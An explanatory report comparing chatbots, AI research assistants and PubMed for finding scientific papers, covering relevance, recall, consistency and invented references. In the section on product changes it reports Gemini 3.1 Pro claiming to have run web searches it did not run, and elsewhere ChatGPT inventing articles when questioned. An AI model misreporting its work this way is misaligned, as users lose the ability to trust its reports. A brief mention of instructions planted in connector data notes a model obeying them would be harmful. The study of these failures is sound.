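Wiley's collection supplies the most relevant snippets of papers and requires the user to log in, according to Anthropic's *Using the Scholar Gateway Connector in Claude*. Tay notes that it is not free. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* says users can make supported apps a source for deep research, which can read from an app but not change anything in it. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* announced a free plugin that connects Codex to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and R&D World lists PubMed among them.

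A chatbot can combine these collections. In Tay's example, the user asks Claude to find recent papers on a topic through Consensus, take the top three, and use Scite to check how many later studies support or dispute each one. Without the connectors, the user would have to move the results between two websites by hand.

Some evidence from outside literature search suggests that connectors improve reliability. In *Agents in biology*, Luebbert describes asking research agents, including Claude and GPT, to retrieve virus sequences from a US government database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build a dependable dataset. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the team added gget virus, a program that retrieves the records by fixed rules. Literature search is unlikely to improve as much, because a relevant paper is harder to specify than a sequence record. But the result suggests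 that even a strong model is much more accurate when it has a reliable way to query a database.

Tay expects a chatbot that uses Scite's server to cite papers that are "almost always real" but to misrepresent some of them, and says the same is true of Scite's own website. Each connector also gives the model another source of outside data, where someone could plant instructions that the model might follow. Too many unused connectors can fill the model's input and make its answers worse. In workplace accounts, an administrator must enable the PubMed connector before anyone can use it, according to Anthropic's *Connectors and skills*.

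Connectors complicate the argument for chatbots. A chatbot that searches Consensus through a connector replaces Consensus's website and answer-writing model, but still relies on its collection and ranking. These may be valuable, since Tay (2026) says in *Lost in the AI Search Maze*, a guide updated in September, that specialised engines such as Consensus and Undermind usually rank papers by relevance better than other tools do.

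Some scientists use AI to write whole literature reviews as well as to answer questions. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Science, an app in which several AI agents divide up a research task and a reviewer agent checks the citations and calculations. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) gives the work of Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, as an example. Lecoq's agents read thousands of papers, store the main claim and key result of each in a database, and write a long review section by section while other agents check it. Such a review used to take Lecoq's team up to two years. Lecoq now has about ten, many over 100 pages long. Anthropic chose the example and gives no error rate, and Lecoq's team is still working with specialists to improve the reviewer agents.

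### The cardiology comparison

The best independent evidence for the chatbots comes from cardiology. A team based mainly in French hospitals compared ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed between August 2025 and January 2026, and published the results in July 2026 as *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*. They searched for research on cardiac resynchronization therapy, in which a pacemaker coordinates the beating of a failing heart. The literature runs from landmark trials in the early 2000s to current work on using AI to select patients, and includes several good systematic reviews.

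The team chose four topics in this field, one for each combination of broad or narrow and established or emerging. They asked the four AI tools about each topic in four wordings, such as "What are the impacts of cardiac resynchronization therapy in heart failure?" They ran three keyword searches of increasing complexity in PubMed. For the broad, established topic, the most complex search was limited to randomised trials from six leading journals. The team took up to ten of the top results from every search.

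ChatGPT could search the web, and the team set Scite to search the open web as well as its own database. The team entered each prompt in a new conversation, and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations was off.

The tools returned 670 references, or 316 different articles after the team removed repeats within each topic. The team then added the 59 studies from four published systematic reviews, one for each topic. The tools had missed 26 of these, so the final pool held 342 articles. Three specialists in heart rhythm disorders scored every article from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (highly relevant), without knowing which tool or review it came from. An article counted as relevant if its average score was above 2.5, which required a 3 from at least two specialists and at least a 2 from the third. Of the 342 articles, 118 met this threshold.

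For each topic, the specialists also chose twelve key references: the ten most relevant original studies, the best systematic review and the best meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others). They agreed well with one another, scoring 0.72 for relevance and 0.70 for key references on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Of the articles that ChatGPT-5 listed, 90% were relevant, compared with 20% for Scite. Key references made up 60% of ChatGPT-5's lists and 10% of Scite's. Elicit, Consensus and PubMed fell in between. Both percentages measure precision, the share of a tool's list that was good. A ten-item list with 60% key references contains six of the twelve that the specialists chose. After adjusting for differences between topics, the team estimated that ChatGPT-5's share of relevant articles was 32 percentage points higher than PubMed's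 (95% confidence interval 15 to 49) and that Scite's was 31 points lower. PubMed did best of all on the narrow, established topic, where 90% of its results were relevant.

The wording of the prompts made no significant difference, and neither did the complexity of the PubMed searches.

ChatGPT-5 may owe some of its lead to a preference for famous papers. The articles it returned had a median of 130 citations, compared with 102 for Consensus, 97 for Elicit, 45 for Scite and 31 for PubMed. Specialists picking the key studies in their own field also tend to choose famous ones. Models also learn such papers best in training, and the experiment could not separate what ChatGPT-5 found on the web from what it had already learned. This preference hardly matters to a clinician who wants the ten papers that everyone in the field cites, but it matters a lot to someone looking for a recent or obscure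 study.

### Longer lists

The team found no fabricated references from any tool in the main test, where lists had at most ten items. They found small errors in titles, author names and DOIs, but could still identify every paper.

They then gave ChatGPT-5 a harder task, asking for as many clinical studies on each topic as the matching systematic review had included, published by the same date. The four lists had 14, 11, 22 and 12 references, or 59 in all. Ten of the 59 (17%) did not exist, and all ten came after the eleventh item in their list. Nine were among the last eleven references in the 22-item list, which covered the broad, emerging topic, and the tenth was the last item in the 12-item list. The 14-item list on the broad, established topic had none, so length alone does not explain the fabrications.

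The team suggests that ChatGPT-5 fabricates references when a request asks for more evidence than is available, but the published review of the broad, emerging topic found 22 suitable studies. It seems more likely that ChatGPT-5's search ran out of results and the model supplied the remaining references from memory.

ChatGPT-5 found 25 of the 59 studies in the reviews, or 42%. Of the 34 it missed, the specialists rated 18 as relevant and chose seven as key references. It also listed 34 items that the reviews did not include, of which 12 were relevant and seven were key references. Judging by the totals, the ten fabrications were among these 34, so 12 of the 24 real additions were relevant. These results support using ChatGPT-5 to supplement the reviews, but not to replace them.

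### How far the cardiology result goes

Cardiac resynchronization therapy is a small part of one medical specialty, and it has well-known trials that are easy to find. The team calls its results preliminary and specific to this setting. They used the free version of every product, and paid versions of Elicit, Scite or ChatGPT might do better. They also ran each prompt only once, although the same prompt can produce a different list when repeated. The four wordings partly make up for this, because they gave each tool four attempts at every topic and the results did not differ significantly.

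The team told ChatGPT-5, but not the other tools, to provide ten references in APA format (a standard citation style) with a DOI for each. They did this to make the outputs comparable, and it probably helped, but it also made it clear to ChatGPT-5 that the goal was a list of references. Scite Assistant, which normally writes summaries, had no such guidance, which may explain some of its poor results.

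The gold standard came partly from the tools' own results, because the specialists could rate only the 342 articles in the pool and the tools had found 316 of them. This is unlikely to have put ChatGPT-5 ahead of Scite, since all five tools contributed and the specialists did not know the source of any article. But an important paper could not count if every tool and all four reviews had missed it, so the results may overstate how well the tools did as a group.

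The team concludes that the higher scores do "not justify standalone use" of ChatGPT-5. They want researchers to search databases such as PubMed as well, use only a few top-ranked references from ChatGPT-5, and have an expert verify those references.

### AstaBench's literature tasks

AstaBench reports different results. It tested GPT-5 in a simple loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. Bragg and colleagues connected the loop to Ai2's own collection, so the setup is more like a chatbot with a scholarly connector than one that searches the open web.

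| Task | GPT-5 in the general loop | Specialised tool |
|---|---|---|
| Finding papers that match a difficult request, computer science | 26.4 | 39.7 (Asta Paper Finder) |
| Finding the paper that answers a question, biology | 82.7 | 90.7 (Asta Paper Finder) |
| Answering multiple-choice questions from full text, biology | 82.7 | 74.7 (FutureHouse Falcon) |
| Writing answers with citations, computer science | 79.8 | 87.7 (Asta Scholar QA) |

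The two biology tasks have only 75 questions each, and the margins of error overlap in both. The specialised tools have a clearer advantage in the other two rows, and the paper-finding result counts against the claim that the stronger model wins. Asta Paper Finder ran on Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o, both older and weaker than GPT-5, but its better search procedure evidently made up for the weaker models. It cost about six cents per request, compared with 43 cents for GPT-5 in the loop.

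The size of that lead depended partly on the instructions. When Bragg and colleagues announced the benchmark in August 2025, Paper Finder's score on the computer science requests was more than double its closest rival's. In October they changed the instructions to reflect the scoring more fairly. The general agents improved, and the lead shrank to about one and a half times. Someone who tells a chatbot exactly what counts as a good result may therefore close some of the gap.

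Other results favour the chatbots. In the general loop, replacing o3, an earlier OpenAI model, with GPT-5 raised the score for cited answers from 66.4 to 79.8 and the score for finding biology papers from 57.3 to 82.7. Inside Scholar QA, GPT-5 did slightly worse than Claude Sonnet 4 (86.2) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (87.7). Bragg and colleagues suspect that OpenAI tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style loops. If the trend continues, they write, there may be "diminishing value in application-specific workflows." They also report that, of the outside tools, only Elicit and SciSpace did better at cited answers than a simple loop with a good model and a comprehensive index of papers.

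The number of searches an agent runs also seems to matter. You.com's search service, which Bragg and colleagues tested without an agent, scored 7.2 on the computer science requests and 36.0 on the biology ones. OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches the open web repeatedly, wrote cited answers about as well as GPT-5 did with the scholarly collection. The two systems used different models, so this is only weak evidence that the open web can replace a scholarly collection.

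AstaBench and the cardiology comparison disagree about which kind of tool finds papers better, but they set different tasks. The cardiologists rated short lists of papers on questions with well-known answers. AstaBench used deliberately difficult computer science requests, and Paper Finder, which did best on them, was not part of the cardiology test. Elicit also scored higher on cited answers than GPT-5 in the loop. Together, the two studies suggest that a chatbot with search picks out the main papers on an established question at least as well as the popular research assistants do, but has no proven advantage on harder searches.

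### Tests from 2026

AstaBench appeared at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 already has successors. The newer tests show how well agents do on scientific questions, but they don't settle how agents compare with Elicit or Consensus.

SciConBench, a benchmark hosted at Princeton University, has agents search the open web and write conclusions to scientific questions, then compares their conclusions with those of experts. It started with about 9,110 questions and grows every month. The best agent in the preprint reached a factual F1 of 0.337, where 1 would mean its answers matched the experts' facts completely. Agents that can find and read pages evidently still miss, or get wrong, much of what an expert would conclude from the evidence.

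Scores on finding papers are lower still. Clauday's *Frontier Agents Hit 9% on Scientific Literature Search*, an automated news summary and so a weaker source, describes a benchmark in which agents must find all the papers that meet certain criteria. The best models scored 9.31%, which is the number of papers in both the agent's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. If ten papers were correct and an agent listed ten, that score would mean it had found fewer than two of them. The same models did much better on general web browsing tests, which suggests that the hard part is understanding long, technical papers well enough to tell which ones meet the criteria.

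## The case for keeping the database search

A 9% score on finding every paper that meets a set of criteria may not matter much to someone who wants three good articles for an essay. It matters far more to librarians and people who write systematic reviews, many of whom do not want either kind of AI tool to replace a search of a database such as PubMed. They argue that a database search returns the same records to everyone who runs it and leaves a written query that others can check for mistakes, while an AI tool gives each person a short list and little idea of what it left out. This argument does not depend on the tools inventing references.

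### What a written query allows

A Boolean search joins terms with AND, which narrows the results, and OR, which widens them. For their teach-back comparison, Ettien and colleagues entered "(teach-back) AND (patient education) AND (discharge)" in PubMed and got 36 records. Anyone who enters the same query with the same date limit should get the same 36. Their query on diets for patients at risk of infection used OR to cover three names for the diet and AND to require either "sepsis" or "length of stay." It returned 98 records.

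Other people can criticise a query like this. A nurse who knows that some authors call teach-back "closing the loop" can see that the search omits the phrase, add it, and count the extra records. Users of an AI tool that ranks papers cannot criticise its results in the same way, because they cannot find a rule that excluded a missing paper.

Adam (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search*, asks that literature searches be "human evaluable" as well as reproducible. Adam also points out that researchers can measure how well an automated search performs only in retrospect, against studies they already know about. This is probably the strongest point on the librarians' side. For a new question, nobody has a complete list of the relevant studies, so readers who want to know whether a review missed anything can judge only the search itself.

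Systematic reviewers therefore document their searches in detail. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (Clark, Barton and colleagues, 2025) is a typical example. The team registered a plan in June 2024. An information specialist designed the search for PubMed, the team translated it for four other databases, and an appendix gives the full query for each database. The databases returned 4,315 records up to 17 January 2025, and following citations to and from relevant papers added 547. After removing duplicates, the team screened 3,071 records, working in pairs, and kept 19 studies. A flow diagram shows how many records they dropped at each stage and why. Its format comes from PRISMA, the standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews.

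Reviewers do not always document their searches well enough for others to repeat them. Ettien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rethlefsen and others that judged the search strategies in systematic reviews to be poorly reported and not reproducible. A Boolean search can be audited only if the reviewers publish the query. Even then, a bad query returns the same bad results every time.

### Thirteen librarians, six chat tools and PubMed

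The comparison by Ettien and colleagues appeared in October 2026, but the thirteen librarians, from ten Massachusetts institutions, ran their tests in August and September 2024. They used ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, OpenEvidence and Perplexity, nearly always in the free versions. For the teach-back question, between four and seven librarians asked each tool for peer-reviewed articles, then repeated the request three times with the word "additional" added, or twice in OpenEvidence, which allowed no more. They did the same with the question about diets.

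The fabrication rates, which ranged from about 70% for ChatGPT to none for OpenEvidence, are now out of date. Most ChatGPT users who recorded a version had GPT-4o mini, a small model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and Ettien and colleagues describe their figures as a baseline for testing newer models.

Two librarians judged whether each real paper was relevant, and a third broke ties. Of the real papers each chat tool found, between 78% (Copilot) and 100% (OpenEvidence) were relevant, compared with 31% of PubMed's records. PubMed's 134 records included 41 relevant papers, about as many as Perplexity (42) and Claude (43) found. But PubMed's came from two searches, while Perplexity's came from 44 requests by several people. Of PubMed's 41 relevant papers, 31 did not appear in any chat tool's results.

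To measure consistency, the librarians counted how many people saw each real paper, took the average, and divided it by the number of people asking. If five people ask and each real paper appears on two people's lists, the score is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 out of 100. The table also gives the number of different references, including fabricated ones, that a user must check for each relevant one.

| Tool, August–September 2024 | References checked per relevant paper | Consistency between people |
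|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 1.0 | 87 |
| Perplexity | 1.1 | 63 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 50 |
| PubMed, simple search | 3.3 | 100 |
| Gemini | 3.7 | 24 |
| Copilot | 4.7 | 32 |
| ChatGPT | 6.2 | 21 |

ChatGPT's score of 21 is close to the lowest possible. With six people asking, the minimum is about 17, which would mean that no two people saw the same real paper. Ettien and colleagues call the scores rough because the number of people and the versions of the tools varied. The ranking still makes sense, because the two most consistent chat tools, OpenEvidence and Perplexity, also invented the fewest references. Looking papers up therefore seems to make results more consistent as well as reduce made-up references.

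When the librarians asked for additional articles, the tools returned repeats about as often as new papers. Someone who keeps seeing the same few titles may conclude that nothing else exists. The tools also returned about five references per request on either topic, while the number of records in a database reflects how much people have written on a subject. Ettien and colleagues worry that this gives users a "flattened" picture of the literature, in which every subject seems to have a handful of papers and each person sees a different handful.

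Librarians have long told students that learning to search will save them time. Ettien and colleagues admit that this argument is hard to make when a chat tool can supply a few relevant articles straight away, and they consider a tool that rarely invents references adequate for that purpose. The PubMed searches were deliberately basic, to match what a non-expert would type. An expert's search would presumably have done better, so the comparison probably understates how well a database works for a trained searcher, though it gives a fairly good picture of how well it works for everyone else.

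### Does the same request still give different papers?

Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026), in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, give the best available answer for recent models. They started from a 2006 review by one of the team, which collected measurements of how calcium binds to a heart muscle protein and drew on 19 papers for its main table. They ran seven deep research agents five times each, with the same instructions to find up to 20 original studies published before 2005 and extract the measurements.

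| Agent | Average share of the 19 papers found | Range or spread over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.7% | 37–74% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.9% | standard deviation of 2.6 points |
| Edison, a literature-search agent | 29.5% | standard deviation of 2.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not among the top three | 5–37% |

Opus found 7 of the 19 papers on one run and 14 on another. Gemini found between one and seven. The counts for GPT-5.5 and Edison varied much less, though they may not have found the same papers each time. None of these four agents invented a reference in any run, and neither did Mistral 3.5. The Chinese agents Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2 still invented 45% and 29% of their distinct references, respectively.

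So for at least some of the best agents, the librarians' finding on consistency still holds, but their finding on fabrication does not. This evidence comes from a single hard task with sources going back to the 1980s. Romanov and colleagues suspect that paywalls account for some of the misses, since 37% of the real papers the agents cited were not openly accessible. They also tested long research reports, whereas the librarians tested quick answers.

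*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* shows how a chatbot's results can differ from those of a database search. For a review on dental implants, the researchers searched PubMed and had ChatGPT's deep research mode search it with the same terms. They found 124 articles and ChatGPT reported 114. ChatGPT then said that 13 articles qualified for the review but listed only 11, and when the researchers asked about the other two, it made up two articles.

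Products also change during use. Romanov and colleagues could not tell which model was running in the agents' deep research modes, so they recorded only the model on offer at the time. Elsewhere in their work, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept failing to run the web searches they requested and typically reported that it had run them, although its predecessor had run such searches well. Someone repeating a search from six months earlier might find that the tool no longer exists in that form.

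Human judgement also varies. Romanov and colleagues asked two scientists with doctoral-level training whether ten papers on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting standards, and the two disagreed on 20.9% of the assessments. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer on all five runs for 92.6% of the assessments. These figures do not show that the model judges better, because it is easier to agree with oneself than with someone else. They do suggest that AI tools are less consistent when searching for papers than when judging papers already found.

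### How much of a published review does Elicit find?

To measure search recall, researchers usually take a published systematic review, ask an AI tool the same question, and count how many of the review's studies it finds. They have tested Elicit this way more than any other research assistant. In early 2025, Elicit introduced a workflow for systematic reviews that, it said, let researchers find papers, screen them and extract data in 80% less time, "without compromising accuracy." The accuracy results the company then announced were for screening and extraction, so they don't show which papers the search missed.

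In an independent test, *Using artificial intelligence for systematic review*, Bernard, Sagawa and colleagues (2025) compared Elicit with an umbrella review (a review of other reviews). Their April 2023 search found 3 of the 17 studies included in the review, according to Lau and Golder (2025) in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*.

Lau and Golder ran a larger test on the paid version, Elicit Pro, in February and March 2025. They chose four recent reviews, two by Golder and two from the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews in health care. For each review, they turned its question into a query, and Elicit picked the 500 papers it ranked most relevant. Elicit then generated screening criteria, Lau and Golder edited them to match the review's own, and Elicit scored each paper against the edited criteria. The table gives the results.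 Precision is the share of papers in a list that belonged in the review.

| Review | Search recall: Elicit | Search recall: review | Precision: Elicit | Precision: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping in young people | 27.6% | 96.6% | 42.1% | 14.7% |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity schemes | 25.5% | 98.0% | 43.3% | 1.0% |
| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 69.2% | 92.3% | 46.2% | 13.8% |
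| Breast reconstruction | 35.6% | 91.1% | 35.6% | 0.7% |
| Average | 39.5% | 94.5% | 41.8% | 7.6% |

Reviewers generally want a search to find at least 90% of the relevant studies. Elicit did best on the question about drugs and worst on public health. Lau and Golder suggest that drug reviews have clearer criteria than public health reviews.

The reviews' scores somewhat overstate their performance, because the answer key contained only the studies that each review had included and any suitable ones that Elicit added. A study that both had missed could not count against either. The precision figures are also not directly comparable, because Elicit's describes a list after automatic screening and the reviews' describe everything that people had yet to screen. Before screening, Elicit's four lists of 500 papers contained 104 of the 195 publications that the reviews had included. That is a precision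 of about 5%, which is within the range of the reviews' own searches, so Elicit's high precision came from its screening.

In the same count, Elicit missed 125 of the 195 publications. It never retrieved 91 of them, and it retrieved the other 34 but screened them out. Semantic Scholar, which Lau and Golder describe as the source of Elicit's papers, held 76 of the 91. High coverage, such as Elicit's figure of 98% of the papers in clinical guidelines, therefore doesn't guarantee that a search will find most of the relevant ones.

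Elicit screened papers inconsistently. Nine of the physical activity papers it accepted dated from before 2015, although Lau and Golder had told it to accept only later ones. It also treated two copies of one paper as different papers, scored them 4.1 and 4.8, and accepted only the second. Among the breast reconstruction papers, it rejected a suitable study that scored 4.8 but accepted others with the same score.

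Results for other reviews and other tools are mostly no better. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* compared Elicit with four reviews on glaucoma, an eye disease. Elicit found 15 of 30 studies for one review, 2 of 32 for another, 6 of 14 for a third and 3 of 30 for the fourth. When the researchers entered a Boolean query for the first review, Elicit found none of the 30, so searches written for databases may not work in these tools. Canada's Drug Agency tried Lens.org, SpiderCite and Microsoft Copilot on seven of its completed projects, and UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching* describes the results as inconsistent from task to task.

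Adam's figures come from a continually updated review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. By October 2025 it had found 18 studies comparing AI search tools with human-designed searches. Median search recall was 17%, but results ranged from 0% to 97%, so the median is a poor guide to any particular tool. Most of these studies must also have tested models that are now well out of date.

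Newer models have not closed the gap, judging by *TaxoBench* (2026), which compares the papers that deep research agents list on a topic with those that experts cite. The best of the first seven agents, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the experts' papers. A later test of three newer agents raised the best figure only to 25.1%, mainly because they listed more papers, which lowered their precision. ChatGPT-5 overlapped with 42% of the studies in the four cardiology reviews, and Opus 4.8 averaged 54% on the heart protein papers, but both tasks had short answer keys, and even these figures are well below 90%.

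### The papers that reviews miss

Supporters of AI tools can fairly reply that these tools find relevant studies that published reviews missed. Lau and Golder sent the reviews' authors a list of the extra papers that Elicit had found, and with their help identified 11 that the reviews should have included. Two were on vaping, one on physical activity, and four each on fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. In Bernard and colleagues' comparison, Elicit found three studies that the review had included and three more that it should have included. In the cardiology comparison, ChatGPT-5 also listed relevant studies that the published reviews lacked.

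The database searches missed the four additional fertility trials because neither MEDLINE, the main part of PubMed, nor Embase indexed any of them. One of the vaping reviews was a report not published in a journal. The physical activity study was in PsycINFO, which the reviewers had searched, but their search terms for economic studies filtered it out. A tool that matches meaning across a very broad collection can avoid both problems because it does not rely on one database's choice of journals or on the author's choice of words.

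*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) measures the second problem in computer science. A carefully developed Boolean search of two sources, arXiv and the bibliography DBLP, still missed about one in seven of the papers already known to be relevant. Most of these were early papers whose abstracts never mention language models, or papers whose authors avoid the field's usual terms. The search also matched 126,244 records, so the reviewer had to take a random sample of about 6,000. A Boolean search returns the same full set to everyone, but that is of limited use when the set is far too large to read.

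Across Lau and Golder's four reviews, relying on Elicit alone would have added 11 publications and missed 125. Running it after the database searches would have taken a few hours and improved all four reviews. Lau and Golder recommend using it this way, and also for early searches, such as estimating the size of a review for a grant application.

Andrew Booth, a professor of evidence synthesis at the University of Sheffield, takes a similar view in *A Discussion of Agentic Tools for Literature Identification*. Booth recommends tools such as Elicit and Undermind, which runs successive searches and follows citations, for scoping a topic and for supplementary searches. Farhad Shokraneh, an information scientist at the University of Bristol whose views Booth includes, goes further, having used Undermind's automatic updates to keep clinical guidelines current, and reports that it "has identified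 all the new relevant papers so far." This is one expert's experience, without a count, but a tool that runs every week may well do better at updating than a librarian who searches once a year.

Booth also doubts that using several of these tools adds as much as it seems to, because Undermind, Elicit and Consensus all depend heavily on Semantic Scholar. The tools tend to miss reports from bodies such as the World Health Organization, and they can list one paper twice as if it were two separate pieces of evidence.

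### What Cochrane and its partners now allow

Cochrane, which sets the standards that many medical reviewers follow, allows review authors to use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. They remain responsible for the result, and a person must oversee the work. Flemyng et al. (2025) set out this joint position for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which publish reviews on health, social policy and the environment.

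Authors must also report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as whether a study is eligible. They should give the tool's name, version, dates of use, purpose and limitations, evidence that it works well enough for that purpose, and any financial interest they have in it. Where practical, they should publish their prompts and the tool's output. Flemyng et al. see dangers in AI, but also think it could act as a second reader, because a single person screening abstracts has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly rejecting a relevant study.

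Commercial tools can make these rules hard to follow. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used Elicit for a second phase of searching and reported the subscription and the months of use. It could not report exactly which model had done each task, because Elicit chooses the model itself. Lau and Golder also found that Elicit shows its screening criteria and scores but not the underlying search query, and they conclude that reviewers therefore cannot use it as their main search.

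The most specific guidance comes from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations that Cochrane and its partners support. In the RAISE ratings that Cochrane reproduced, as they stood in February 2026, Undermind, Elicit and Asta's paper finder are rated acceptable for early exploration of the literature but not for any formal retrieval of evidence. Cochrane is also testing Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which it chose from 48 submissions, on real reviews. It says the choice is not an endorsement, and it expected results in the latter part of 2026.

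### Having AI write the query

People can also have a language model write the Boolean query, then run it in the database. Anyone can read the query, correct it and run it again, so the model's inconsistency does less harm. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a survey of research on keeping medical guidelines up to date, reports that language models can write search syntax but do not yet retrieve studies reliably enough for systematic reviews.

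Early attempts to have chatbots write database searches went badly. In the largest of the three studies of searching that Clark and colleagues found, ChatGPT wrote 112 searches with each of five prompts. The searches missed 68% of the relevant studies with the best prompt and 92% with the worst. Some early AI-written searches also used subject headings that do not exist in PubMed's vocabulary, according to UBC Wiki's summary of a 2023 paper.

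*Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026) reports much better results from splitting the job into steps. A model first breaks the review's question into the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, then turns these into search terms. Over 81 published reviews, the resulting queries found 87% of the included studies on average, and 62 of the queries found every one. When the question descriptions that came with the dataset replaced the first step, the queries found only 62% of the included studies on average.

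Three of the queries included in the average found none of the studies they should have. A librarian can catch such a failure before the review begins by checking whether the query retrieves a few papers that certainly belong in the review. Lau and Golder suggest using Elicit to find these papers, since its lists are short and a large share of the results are relevant.

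## Does the cited work exist?

Readers can assume that a paper found through PubMed exists, even if it is irrelevant or out of date, but they cannot assume this of a paper cited by an AI tool. Supporters of chatbots and supporters of research assistants disagree about whether web search is enough to solve this problem or whether the tool must draw on a fixed collection of papers. The question matters less to those who would keep the database search central, because their references come from the database.

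Models are known to invent references when they answer from memory. The effect of search is harder to judge because several well-known tests either had no search or did not record whether it ran.

### Why models invent references from memory

A model answering from memory writes whatever reference seems likely, which is usually correct for famous papers and often wrong for obscure ones. A rarely cited paper appears little in the training text, so the model fills in missing details from other papers with similar titles, authors or journals.

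Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, describes a request to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making," with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Niimi traced some of the surnames to one real paper, the start of the title to another and the journal to a third.

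Niimi then had GPT-4.1 suggest five recent papers on each of twenty computer science topics, without search, and looked up all 100 by hand in Google Scholar. Seventeen did not exist, 68 existed but had errors in their details, and 15 were completely right. For the papers that existed, Niimi scored how closely GPT-4.1's version matched the true record, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in the paper's citation count. Niimi places a turning point at around 90 citations and a ceiling near 1,200, beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduced records almost word for word. These thresholds are rough because they come from so few records in a single field.

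Models recall some details of a reference better than others. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journals, volumes and page numbers. Niimi found that it had hardly learned publication years, whereas Topaz and colleagues found years among the most reliable details. Niimi's result may be due to the prompt, which asked for recent papers and showed 2023 as the sample year. GPT-4.1 also made mistakes with much-cited papers, sometimes merging two whose titles and authors overlapped.

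Later stages of training can make the problem worse. Developers adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers, and Niimi, drawing on earlier research, argues that this penalises "I don't know" and rewards confident, well-formed answers. Benchmarks can have the same effect. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, points out that a benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question, which gives laboratories a reason to train them to do so.

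Asking for a minimum number of papers can also lead a model to fabricate some. In an audit of ten models, Naser told each to cite only papers it was confident existed and to list at least eight. A model that can recall only five papers on a topic cannot follow both instructions. This fits the cardiology test, where ChatGPT-5's fabrications came late in its longer lists.

Naser goes further and argues that asking for references causes the fabrication, because the models gave no references in 3,030 answers to questions that did not ask for any. But the instructions for those questions told the models not to cite specific papers, so the result does not show what they would do without that instruction.

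### How often models invent references without search

*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) summarises an early study that is still useful as history. In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines. With GPT-3.5, 55% of the references did not exist, compared with 18% with GPT-4. Of the references that did exist, 43% and 24% respectively had substantive errors. Rao and Callison-Burch count Walters and Wilder's study among those that tested models without web search.

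Linardon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later model, in June 2025. They asked for six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 references, and received 176 references. After searching Google Scholar, Scopus, PubMed and other databases, and finally the journals' websites, they concluded that 35 of the references (19.9%) did not exist. They do not mention web search in their method, so ChatGPT may have used it for some of the reviews, although the many wrong details are more typical of answers from memory.

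The reviews covered three mental disorders that differ in how much researchers have written about them. For major depressive disorder, 6% of the references did not exist, compared with 28% for binge eating disorder and 29% for the less familiar body dysmorphic disorder. This is what one would expect if recall depends on how often a paper appears in the training text. Narrowing the topic had a less regular effect. In a review of digital treatments for binge eating disorder, 11 of 24 references did not exist, compared with 6 of 36 in a general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, the general review did worse. GPT-4o wrote each review only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

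A working DOI was poor evidence that a reference was real. GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of these led to a real but unrelated article. Someone who only checked that the link opened would accept those 21 references. The reader also has to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

Naser's much larger audit, published in 2026, used software to check almost 70,000 references from ten models without search against three scholarly databases. Under a strict cut-off, which also rejects many real papers, the share of references that failed ran from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Under a looser cut-off, the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. Naser sorted the references that failed the strict test by how closely they resembled real ones. About 58% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the cut-off, 31% were corrupted versions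 of real titles, and only 6% had no detectable resemblance to anything in the databases.

The apparent progress between models also depends on the cut-off. GPT-5-mini's rate was about 34 percentage points below the older GPT-4o-mini's on the strict measure, but only about 7 points below it on the looser one. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than Haiku 3.5 on both measures, so a newer model from the same company is not always safer.

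Every model did worse when the prompt asked for recent advances (a 74.1% failure rate on the strict measure) than when it asked for the most influential papers (55.0%). Both figures are higher than most models' overall rates, probably because those rates include an easier task, picking five papers from a list. The failure rate was 26.6% in AI research, where papers are abundant online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where more of the literature is behind paywalls.

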